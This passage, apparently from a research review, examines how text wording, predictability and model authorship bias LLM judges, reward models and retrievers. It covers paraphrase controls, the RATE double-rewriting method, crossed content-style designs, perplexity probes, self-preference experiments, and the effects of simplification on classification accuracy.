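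The neutral edit should change about as much text as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrases on a small Llama model that advised whether patients could manage at home. The model changed its advice in 6% of cases when the paraphrase changed 5% of tokens, and in 14% when the paraphrase changed 60%. Adding "Thanks for reading!" is therefore a weak control for rewriting a whole paragraph.

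A repeat of an earlier experiment on patients' gender and writing style added matched paraphrases as a control. Only 5 of 120 tests found a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did, and all five concerned expressive language (exclamations and words such as "really") in the smaller of two models. Measuring how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same was not a sufficient control. The effect exceeded this random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

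A paraphrase may shift the meaning too, which makes the control too strict and can hide a real effect. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. Simplifying and paraphrasing might each change 15% of answers, but only simplifying would show a preference if all of its changes favoured the simplified text while the paraphrasing changes went both ways. Yang and colleagues measured the direction of changes in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered a Qwen model's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, although gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

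Researchers can also use a neutral rewrite to measure the damage that rewriting itself does. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) first compares the original questions with a standard-English rephrasing to measure the effect of rewriting, then compares that rephrasing with versions in other styles to measure the effect of style.

### Rewriting twice

Even a careful rewriting model changes more than its instructions require. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever change it was asked to make. Reber and colleagues developed a double-rewriting method, RATE, to cancel such side effects when testing reward models, which score answers and help train other language models. A model rewrites the text in the other style, then rewrites the result back into the first style. RATE compares the reward model's scores for these two rewrites and leaves out the original.

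If R is the score a version receives, the effect of simplicity is

- for a formal original: R(made simple) − R(made simple, then formal again)
- for a simple original: R(made formal, then simple again) − R(made formal)

The overall effect is the average across all the texts. The two formulas can give different results, so it helps to report them separately.

Suppose a set of formal passages wins 50% of its contests against a fixed set of rivals. A model rewrites the formal passages in simple language, and the simple versions win 58%. The model then makes the simple versions formal again, and the new formal versions win 60%.

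- Naive effect of simplicity: 58 − 50 = +8 points
- Effect of rewriting alone: 60 − 50 = +10 points
- Corrected effect of simplicity: 58 − 60 = −2 points

The passages gained because a model had rewritten them, not because the language was simple. The simple version's 2-point deficit against the formal one may be due to chance. Suppose there were 1,000 contests and the two rewrites had different results in 200 of them, with the simple version winning 90 and the formal one 110. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

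Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, which also removed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which correctly suggests no effect. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos increased the error of the simpler methods, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

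For real reward models, comparing the average scores of different answers also gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average needs two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same in both directions, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the text's style and content. A model that drops qualifications when it simplifies but adds technical claims when it formalises would break the first assumption. Win rates can break the second, because a passage that already wins 95% of its comparisons has little room to gain.

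Another possible problem is that one version has passed through the rewriting model twice and the other only once. If each pass makes the prose smoother, the version made formal again has an advantage, which could explain the −2 in the example. An experimenter can check this by having the model rephrase the simple version without changing its style, so that both versions have had two passes.

Some texts don't suit the method. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the final version included the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites to find such cases and avoided the datasets that produced them. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60.

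### Crossing content with style

The designs so far try to hold content constant, so they can't show how much style matters compared with content. A crossed design varies both. Each text has a sound and a flawed version, and each of these appears in plain and polished wording. The scores in this example, out of 10, are invented:

| Content | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
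| Sound | 7.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Flawed | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Effect of soundness | +3.0 | +1.5 | |

This judge scores polished answers higher, and polish halves the penalty for the flaw. It still scores the sound plain answer above the flawed polished one, so content matters more than style in this case. A paired test on sound answers alone would have found polish's half-point effect but missed its larger effect on flawed answers.

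The design also exposes judges that only seem unbiased. A judge that gives every text nearly the same score has little style bias, but it also can't recognise good content, as *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The more obvious the flaws an experimenter chooses, the more important content will look relative to style. Using errors that range from subtle to glaring, preferably ones that people really make, gives a fairer picture. The flaws also have to remain after the rewriting, which they didn't at first when Mishra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 restyle incorrect medical answers.

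### Other explanations to rule out

Simplifying a text often removes facts. Rewriting can also add them, especially if the rewriting model has been given the question and can put the answer into the passage. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) tests for this by deleting the correct answer from passages or inserting it. The deletions match exact strings, so an answer worded differently would remain. A simpler precaution is to withhold the question from the rewriting model so that it can't select facts to suit the question.

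Length may also cause a preference. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers may also contain more, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length, but they suggest keeping rewrites within 25% of each other in length.

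The order of presentation can matter more than meaning or style. In the same experiment, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the two answers switched places. Presenting every pair in both orders stops either text from benefiting from its position, but it also makes a real preference look weaker. If order decides 40% of pairs and a model picks the plain text in 80% of the others, the plain text's overall share is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%.

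*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. In the 27 runs with the necessary records, the order in which the descriptions were shown decided the model's choice for a median of 40% of items. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, it chose them 83% of the time in pairs that order did not decide, but 63% of the time overall.

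The same data show why comparing human-written text with model-written text is a poor test of a preference for simplicity. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them in 36%. Beyond this shared preference, a model favoured its own descriptions by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, so using a rewriting model from another company would not have removed the problem. A rewriter from a different model family is still a sensible precaution, because these models date from 2024 or earlier and Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour their own family. But the main remedy is to compare model-written text only with other model-written text.

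Experiments on predictability also need the tested model's own probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) could measure perplexity for only the nine open models among its twelve judges. These judges favoured their own outputs even among the quarter of texts most predictable to them, clearly on the coding test LiveCodeBench but only slightly on HealthBench.

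### Checking that the meaning is the same

Automatic similarity scores are the easiest check to run and among the least sensitive. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured similarities of 0.997 to 0.999, out of a maximum of 1, between their rewrites and the originals, even for the heavily hedged rewrites. The hedged rewrites scored 0.895 on AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, while the other three kinds scored 0.963 to 0.982. Removing the hedges and expressions of certainty raised the 0.895 to 0.935, so those phrases explain only part of the gap.

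*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) shows that a similarity score can stay high even when few of a text's facts survive. The researchers deleted parts of texts and had a language model reconstruct them. Four annotators, who didn't know how much had been deleted, then labelled individual facts as preserved, distorted or missing. When a tenth of the text remained, only 3% of the facts were preserved, but BERTScore, a popular similarity measure, was still about 0.84.

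People can notice changes in meaning that a similarity score misses, but asking them for a general rating may not work well. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) notes that annotators often disagree when they rate simplified texts. Labelling facts one by one is a narrower task. The number of texts also matters, because if raters find no change of meaning in 20 rewrites, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If they find none in 100 rewrites, the upper limit is about 3%.

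An entailment model estimates whether one text must be true if another is, and it should compare a rewrite with its original in both directions. Testing only whether the rewrite follows from the original would catch an added claim that a drug is safe, but would miss a side effect that the rewrite left out. Testing whether the original follows from the rewrite catches that omission.

Entailment models make many mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues used one to identify which of two answers a written explanation favoured. On human explanations, it was right 81% to 88% of the time in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba. On the judges' explanations, it agreed with human annotators 72% of the time, whereas the annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time. Checking rewrites is a different task, so an experimenter should measure the model's error rate on rewrites with known changes.

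### Answering questions from the rewrite

Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, tested whether readers of a simplified text could still answer questions about the original. They used 60 newspaper passages with three multiple-choice questions each. Besides four possible answers, readers could choose "unanswerable". The 112 readers, all native English speakers, saw the originals, simplifications by people or the outputs of nine automatic systems:

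| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% |
| Simplified by people | 77.2% |
| MUSS, the best automatic system | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT | 74.4% |
| Keep it Simple, the worst system | 20.5% |

Readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable for every automatic system. They also marked 12% to 14% of the questions on human-written texts as unanswerable, although all of those questions should have had answers. Many of the unanswerable marks against the best system may therefore be mistakes, and the fair standard for a rewrite is the original's score, not 100%. When a second person answered the questions for six passages, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.437 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

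The test easily exposed the problems with Keep it Simple, which deleted and invented content, but it is too coarse to tell good rewrites apart. MUSS's rewrites led to only four fewer correct answers out of 180 than the original text. Agrawal and Carpuat found that the ranking became stable in samples of more than 40 passages, or about 120 questions. But they drew all the samples from the same 60 passages, so the larger ones overlapped heavily and would have tended to produce similar rankings anyway.

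A model can answer the questions instead of people. In one test, UnifiedQA ranked the systems in much the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.84, or 0.74 without Keep it Simple), but it couldn't distinguish systems that performed similarly. It also answered more questions correctly from the human simplifications than from the originals. This is a serious drawback in experiments on wording, because easier language could raise the score enough to hide the loss of a fact. Such questions also don't detect added facts, or losses in parts of the text that no question covers.

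### A protocol

The following steps test whether a model prefers simple to formal wording:

1. **Make the versions.** Start with formal texts by human writers and have a model simplify each one. From the simple version, make two more, one formal again and one rephrased but still simple. Compare these last two, which have both had two passes. *VoirDire* (2026) has a useful instruction for the rewriting prompt: "Keep every fact, number, name and claim. Do not add anything new."

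2. **Check the meaning.** Run an entailment model in both directions, then have people compare the facts in at least 100 pairs. If one version fails, drop its partner too, so that both styles cover the same texts.

3. **Measure the wording.** Record each version's length, Flesch-Kincaid grade and, where possible, perplexity under the tested model. Discard pairs that differ in length by more than 25%.

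4. **Run the comparison in both orders.** Count a pair as a tie if the order decides it. As a positive control, repeat part of the test with an instruction to favour simple language.

5. **Use enough pairs.** An 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 200 pairs without ties, and a 55–45 preference takes about 780. If order decides 40% of pairs, the second figure means starting with 1,300. Repeated runs on the same pair don't count as new pairs. To draw conclusions about models in general, test several.

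6. **Add a human baseline.** Give people the same pairs and task, because they may share the preference. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer model-improved scientific texts, especially for clarity. Don't reveal who or what wrote each version. Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) favoured model-edited abstracts when they knew the source, but showed no significant preference when they had to guess. Showing that a model picks simple text 60% of the time and people 55% takes about 1,500 judgements from each, if the two samples are independent.

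## Does predictability itself cause the preference?

A model that favours low-perplexity text may be responding to predictability itself or to something that usually comes with it, such as clear structure or common vocabulary. If predictability is the cause, a model choosing between two texts should prefer the one with lower perplexity under that model, and should have no preference when the two are equally predictable. Researchers have tested both predictions on retrievers and automatic judges.

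### Retrievers before and after relevance fine-tuning

Much of the early evidence on source bias came from retrievers such as ANCE and TAS-B, which were built by fine-tuning BERT directly on MS MARCO relevance labels. A preference in these retrievers could come from either BERT's pretraining or the fine-tuning. Xion and Nejdl's *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* therefore uses four retrievers that could already match queries with documents before training on relevance labels: Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever. AugTriever, for example, learns from queries that a program generates from the documents.

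They tested the retrievers before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, using the scientific abstracts and Wikipedia documents of Dai and colleagues together with Llama 2's rewrites. The table gives relative Δ for the first result, in per cent, where a negative value means that model-written text ranks higher:

| Retriever | SciFact abstracts | Wikipedia documents (NQ320K) |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 19.9 → −25.5 | 17.7 → −22.6 |
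| E5 | −117.2 → −37.7 | 51.0 → −17.2 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-TQGen+) | −11.3 → −75.9 | −95.6 → 7.4 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-All) | 8.4 → −71.4 | −91.3 → −5.3 |

Before fine-tuning, four of the eight results favoured human-written text and four favoured model-written text. Afterwards, seven favoured model-written text. Contriever is the most informative case because it averages its token vectors, as the theorem of Wang and colleagues requires, but it favoured the human-written versions on both datasets before fine-tuning.

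Xion and Nejdl conclude that fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards model-written text. But in three of the eight cases, fine-tuning weakened or reversed a preference for such text. Huang and colleagues found much the same with other retrievers.

Some of the percentages also rest on few queries. SciFact has 300 test queries. In Contriever's reversal there, the number of queries with a relevant human-written abstract ranked first fell from 83 to 72, while the number with a model-written one ranked first rose from 68 to 93. Chance could produce either the original lead of 15 queries or the later lead of 21. The reversal on NQ320K is much more reliable, because a lead of about 300 queries for the human-written documents became a lead of about 500 for the model-written ones. AugTriever's results on SciFact are the least reliable, because fine-tuning damaged both versions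 so badly that they put a relevant abstract first for fewer than 10% of queries, down from about 46%.

In a further experiment, Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned the four retrievers on NQ320K queries, once with the human-written documents and once with Llama 2's rewrites of them, then did the same with SciFact. In all eight comparisons, training on rewrites moved the preference towards model-written text. With NQ320K, for example, Contriever's relative Δ was 96.4% after training on the human-written documents and −49.7% after training on the rewrites.

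The queries and labels were the same in both conditions, so a fixed preference for predictable text can't explain the difference. A retriever might still have learned from the rewrites to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. It might also have learned individual documents in the wording it was trained on, since the training documents came from the test collection. That overlap could explain why the result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who trained a retriever on human-written passages from Natural Questions and tested it mostly on other collections. Their retriever favoured model-written text.

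### Measuring perplexity inside the retriever

Earlier work measured perplexity with ordinary BERT, which gives a document the same value whichever retriever ranks it. Such a measure can't explain why one retriever changes its preference during training. Xion and Nejdl therefore built a probe that estimates how predictable a passage is to the retriever itself:

1. Attach BERT's original word-prediction layer to the retriever.
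2. Use this combination to calculate the perplexity of a relevant human-written passage and of its rewrite.
3. Use the retriever to score both passages against the query.
4. Count an agreement if the passage with the lower perplexity has the higher score.

If perplexity is unrelated to the scores, the agreement rate should be about 50%. On SciFact it was 42.2% for Contriever before fine-tuning and 46.1% afterwards. The other rates, for Contriever and E5 on both datasets, were also near or below 50%. With about 300 pairs, chance alone would usually give between 44% and 56%. The 46.1% is therefore consistent with no relation, but the 42.2% suggests that Contriever slightly favoured passages that were harder for it to predict.

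Agreement near 50% may not count against the perplexity view, because the probe may not measure perplexity well. The word-prediction layer was trained on the vectors of the original BERT, and later training changes those vectors. If the layer doesn't work well on the changed vectors, the perplexities are mostly noise, which would also produce this result. Contriever, one of the two retrievers in this probe, was the exception when Wang and colleagues reattached the layer.

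After fine-tuning, Contriever ranked the model-written abstract first more often than the human-written one. If the rewrites were more predictable to it in nearly every pair, as they are to ordinary BERT, the agreement rate between predictability and ranking should have been above 50%, but it was not. Either fine-tuning changed which texts Contriever can predict, or the probe is faulty. A researcher could check the probe by running it on passages with scrambled words, which should have much higher perplexity than the originals.

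Another objection is that a loss of content could offset a real effect of predictability. Llama 2's versions of the Wikipedia documents were on average 13% shorter than the originals. A rewrite that omits a detail mentioned in the query may score lower even if its smoother wording helps it. The probe also treats tiny and large differences in perplexity the same, which would dilute an effect that appears only when the difference is large.

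If the probe works, it shows that a retriever doesn't usually give a higher rank to whichever version is more predictable to it. Predictability could still make a small contribution, hidden by the noise and the changes of content.

### Why a text's source is a poor instrument

The regression of Wang and colleagues appeared to avoid these problems, but it works only if a document's source, human or model, affects the score through perplexity alone. If model-written text also has some other trait that retrievers reward, such as a clearer structure, then

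score gap = β × perplexity gap + γ × trait gap

where β is the effect of perplexity and γ the effect of the trait. Wang and colleagues' method divides the score gap by the perplexity gap, which gives

estimate = β + γ × (trait gap ÷ perplexity gap)

The estimate equals β only if the second part is zero. Suppose that rewrites score 0.2 higher than the originals and have a perplexity 0.4 lower. The estimate is then 0.2 ÷ −0.4, or −0.5, whatever the reason for the score gap. If clearer structure accounts for 0.15 of the gap, perplexity accounts for the other 0.05, and its true effect is 0.05 ÷ −0.4, or about −0.13. If structure accounts for the whole gap, perplexity has no effect.

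Even a low p-value shows only that a retriever scores human-written and model-written documents differently, not which difference between them is responsible. The perplexity predicted from source has just two values, one for each group, so replacing it with length would divide the documents the same way and give the same p-value. On NQ320K, the rewrites are about 25 words shorter than the originals, so if they scored 0.2 higher, the regression would give an "effect of length" of −0.008 per word.

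Wang and colleagues accept that a rewrite may be more coherent and that coherence may affect relevance. If so, a text's source could affect its score through coherence as well as through perplexity. They argue that perplexity is different because language models generate text with low perplexity as a goal, whereas people don't aim for it when they write. That may explain why the perplexity gap between the sources is so large, but coherence could still produce the score gap.

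Wang and colleagues' temperature check allows a rough test of whether the preference works only through perplexity. On SCIDOCS, raising the rewriting model's temperature from 0 to 0.6 narrowed the perplexity gap from 0.41 to 0.38. If perplexity were the only cause, the score gap should also have narrowed by about 7%. But the BERT retriever's score gap was about 0.94 at both temperatures, calculated by multiplying its coefficient (−2.29 at temperature 0 and −2.46 at 0.6) by the perplexity gap. RoBERTa's score gap also stayed nearly constant. This is only a hint that something besides perplexity contributes, because Wang and colleagues describe the changes in the coefficients as no larger than sampling error.

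A stronger test would use rewrites by several language models. If perplexity alone causes the preference, a model whose rewrites have half the perplexity gap of another's should also produce half the score gap. If the two gaps don't rise and fall together, some other trait of the rewrites affects the scores.

### Self-preference among predictable answers

For automatic judges, the equivalent question is whether self-preference disappears when a judge's own answers are no more predictable to it than the others. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins examined this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models graded one another's outputs and their own. On two of the three benchmarks, a program could determine whether an output really met each criterion. The researchers measured self-preference as a ratio:

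ratio = share of failed criteria that the judge passes in its own outputs ÷ average share in unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The largest ratio was GPT-5's on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose criteria are software tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20. Some of this gap may arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but the ratios were still between 5 and 12 when the researchers compared GPT-5 with three strong models, using only tests that both had failed.

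For each of the nine open models, they sorted the outputs of all twelve models by how predictable they were to that judge, then recalculated the ratio within the most predictable quarter. The middle column of the table is a simple average of the nine judges' published ratios:

| Benchmark | All outputs | Most predictable quarter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) |
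| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) |

The LiveCodeBench result is evidence that something besides predictability causes self-preference, though LiveCodeBench outputs are programs rather than prose. On HealthBench, these nine judges had no self-preference on average, so perplexity had little to explain. On IFEval, a slight self-preference disappeared among the most predictable outputs, as expected if perplexity explains the preference.

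Even with the LiveCodeBench result, perplexity could still explain some of the preference. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable ones within it. The other three quarters can't be used to check this, because they contain few of the judges' own outputs. A stricter test would pair each of a judge's outputs with another model's output of nearly the same perplexity.

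Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges to guess which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition may be part of the cause, but a judge might recognise a text because it is predictable. Length may also be a cause. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest quarter, perhaps because errors in long programs are harder to find.

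### Answers in two languages

Judges also tend to favour answers in English over answers in other languages, and a natural explanation is that English is more predictable to them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with questions from MMMLU, a multiple-choice test that professionals translated into 14 languages. The judge received a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, often in different languages, and had to pick the better answer. The researchers measured its preference as the difference between the log probabilities of its two possible choices.

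Measuring the perplexity of a short answer is difficult because a model may find an answer surprising only for its phrasing. The researchers therefore recorded how each judge would naturally answer the question and had GPT-4.1 put both answers into that phrasing. They then calculated perplexity over only the words that carried the answer. Finally, they compared two regressions:

- preference = a + b × difference in log perplexity
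- preference = a + b × difference in log perplexity + an effect for each language pair

The correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference means that perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language as a variable improved the predictions, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

Some of this correlation may reflect knowledge rather than bias. When a judge model has learned the right answer to a question, it will assign that answer a higher probability and will also choose it because it is correct. The correlation is therefore a poor estimate of how much predictability biases a judge's choices.

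The separate effect of language is also less certain than it looks, because the perplexity measurements contain errors. Suppose a judge's preferences depend only on log perplexity, with lower values preferred, and the true values average 1 for English answers and 3 for Yoruba answers. Suppose also that half of the variation in the measured values within each language is random error. If an English and a Yoruba answer both measure 2, the English measurement is probably too high and the Yoruba one too low, and the best estimates of their true values are 1.5 and 2.5. The judge would favour the English answer, and the regression would attribute this preference to language.

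Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in measured perplexity could inflate the apparent effect of language. The error in this example is largest for the languages a judge predicts worst, so it could produce the pattern they found for Yoruba and Chinese. Their results rule out measured perplexity as a full explanation of the judges' choices, but not true perplexity. The results are also only indirect evidence about two wordings in the same language, since a judge may understand Yoruba poorly but should understand both plain and formal English.

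### Identical text with different labels

A judge's score can change even when the text, and so its predictability, stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, such as an event or a character. Each model chose a set of 20, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then rated the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because the models only chose from the sentences they were given, the sets couldn't differ in writing style.

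In the main experiment, the researchers paired sets a judge had chosen with sets chosen by other models that the judge had already rated about equally. The judge then rated each set six more times, three times labeled as its own selection and three times labeled as another language model's. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled as the judge's own, while who had really chosen them made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, six of them both raised scores under that label and lowered them under the other.

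The effect also appeared with ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Predictability can't explain these changes, because the judges rated the same text under both labels. An experiment that tells judges who wrote the text could therefore find self-preference that has nothing to do with wording. In most tests of wording, though, the judge sees no label, so the label effect could matter only if the judge guesses who wrote the text.

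Chae and colleagues go further and argue against familiarity as a cause of self-preference in general. Each model chose ingredients in a recognisable pattern, so its own sets should have been the most familiar to it. Yet when the judges rated the sets without labels, self-preference disappeared (an estimated 0.003 points) once the analysis adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

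This argument is a weak test of the perplexity view. The sentences came from a shared list and appeared in random order, so a judge's own sets were probably hardly more predictable as text than the others. If low perplexity causes self-preference, removing most of the perplexity differences should also remove the self-preference, which is what happened.

Changing the wording of real answers also reduces self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the share of contests a judge awarded to its own answers, minus the share awarded to them by the combined verdicts of stronger models. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively style, this difference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Wording therefore seems to have caused more than half of the self-preference in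 these two models. But the rewriting probably made the answers more alike in both style and perplexity, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### An experiment that would separate predictability from style

All these experiments are hard to interpret because changing a text's perplexity usually changes something else about it. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the texts the same and changing how predictable they are to the model. For example, they could train one copy of BERT further on formal documents and another on plain versions of the same documents, using only word prediction. The formal style would become more predictable to the first copy and the plain style to the second.

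They would then fine-tune both copies on identical relevance labels and have them rank the same pairs of formal and plain passages, on subjects that neither copy had met in the extra training. The two views predict different results:

| Relevant passages in the labels | If predictability is the cause | If the labels are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Half formal, half plain | Each copy favours the style it trained on | Neither copy favours a style |
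| Mostly formal | The formal copy favours formal text more | Both copies favour formal text equally |
| Mostly plain | The plain copy favours plain text more | Both copies favour plain text equally |

Both copies would rank the same passages, so differences in length, coherence or content between passages could not explain why the copies' preferences differed. The researchers would need to confirm that the copies still differed in perplexity after fine-tuning. They would also need to test how well each copy retrieves documents from a collection in a single style, because training on a style may help a model process the content of text in that style as well as predict its wording. The same design would work for a small open model used as a judge.

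Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way, but they could run a cheaper test with familiar phrases. Reversing "research and development" to "development and research" makes a sentence less predictable but keeps its words, length and Flesch-Kincaid grade. As a control, researchers could reverse a pair with no usual order, such as "lemons and onions". The reversed familiar phrases may sound clumsy, so the judge should be asked to score only factual accuracy. If reversing familiar phrases lowered the scores and reversing the control pairs didn't, predictability would be the most likely cause.

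## What happens when the passage a model reads is simplified

Most of the experiments so far gave a model competing texts and measured which one it favoured. Wording can also matter when a model reads only one passage. A model that classifies a news story or writes a headline for it might do better with short sentences and common words, as many people do. But if it makes more mistakes on plain text, its answer will reflect less of the information in a plainly written source.

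### Changed labels without correct answers

The first experiment to include a large language model found that simplifying a text often changed the label the model gave it. *Simpler becomes Harder* (Anschütz, Mosca and Groh, 2024) compared the labels that 11 models gave to original sentences and to simplified versions that people had written or matched by hand. Ten were small classifiers for a single task, such as identifying the topic or emotion of a text in English, German or Italian. The eleventh was GPT-3.5, tested only on English.

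On average, simplifying a sentence changed the label a model gave it about 20% of the time, and on the English Newsela articles the rate reached 50%. Stronger simplifications changed more labels. GPT-3.5 changed its labels much less often than the small classifier when deciding whether news was fake, but only slightly less often on the other tasks.

The texts came without correct labels to check against, so these rates don't show that simplification made the models less accurate. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 originals correctly. If simplification turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, 20 labels change but the model still gets 80 right. Many of the changes were also small. When Anschütz and colleagues ignored shifts between neighbouring sentiment ratings, such as four stars and five, the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points.

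They concluded that the models' pretraining data contained too little plain language. But they didn't compare the simplifications with ordinary paraphrases, and they acknowledged that even simplifications written by people can contain factual errors, in which case a new label might be correct.

### Six datasets and nine simplifiers

In a follow-up study, *(Dis)improved?!*, Anschütz, Damaratskaya and colleagues (2025) used labeled news texts from six datasets, three in English, two in German and one in Russian. Nine automatic simplifiers rewrote the texts. Four language models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Aya Expanse 8B and GPT-4o-mini) then classified each version by topic or sentiment, and also wrote headlines for three of the datasets. The models weren't told which texts had been simplified.

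In English, accuracy mostly fell. The largest falls were on a dataset of 4,846 sentences of financial news, each labelled positive, negative or neutral. The table gives each simplifier's average Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) and the percentage of its rewrites that FactCC, a model trained to detect factual inconsistencies, judged consistent with the original. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant:

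| Simplifier | Reading ease | Judged consistent | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISSIM (splits sentences) | 59.4 | 96.3 | +8.0* | −7.1* | −2.9 |
| MILES (replaces words) | 61.8 | 96.2 | −9.0* | −4.0* | −4.1* |
| Cochrane | 73.3 | 54.5 | −20.6* | −10.1* | −14.8* |
| Medeasi | 65.7 | 91.5 | −1.1 | −2.0* | −1.0* |
| SimplifyText | 65.5 | 73.9 | −14.4* | −6.0* | −9.8* |
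| MUSS | 59.0 | 95.3 | −7.0* | −4.7* | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8 | 96.3 | −6.5* | −2.0 | −0.7 |

On the original sentences, which had a reading ease of 55.4, the three models were right 68.2%, 78.2% and 80.8% of the time. Depending on the simplifier, they lost anywhere from almost none to a fifth of all answers.

With GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, losses were significant in only four of the 12 classification results (three English datasets, each tested on four language models), and three of those four came from Llama 3.1 8B. This is partly because the researchers, to save money, tested these rewrites on only 970 of the financial sentences, so a loss had to be larger to count as significant. In the table's last column, for example, a loss of 1.0 point on the full dataset is significant, but a loss of 3.2 points on the smaller set is not.

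Simplification hurt topic classification less than sentiment classification. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four broad categories, Cochrane's rewrites changed the four models' accuracy by between −2.7 and +1.2 points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not fall significantly on either English topic dataset with any simplifier.

Headline quality fell more consistently. The researchers scored headlines with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a headline shares, in the same order, with the published one. Headlines written from the original texts scored 23 to 27 out of 100. Scores fell by 6.0 to 7.4 points on Cochrane's rewrites, but by at most 1.0 on GPT-4o-mini's. ROUGE-L may exaggerate the harm, because the model can't copy a word into the headline once a simplifier has replaced it. But an automatic judge that compared the headlines with the published ones also found a clear decline for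 Cochrane and almost none for GPT-4o-mini.

### Did the simplifiers change the meaning?

The largest losses came from the simplifiers that were least faithful to the original. Cochrane, which had the largest, was fine-tuned to simplify paragraphs of medical text, but here it rewrote single sentences about company finances. Nearly half of its rewrites failed the consistency check. SimplifyText, which had the second-largest losses, uses the same approach as Keep it Simple, the system that deleted and invented a lot of content in Agrawal and Carpuat's reading test.

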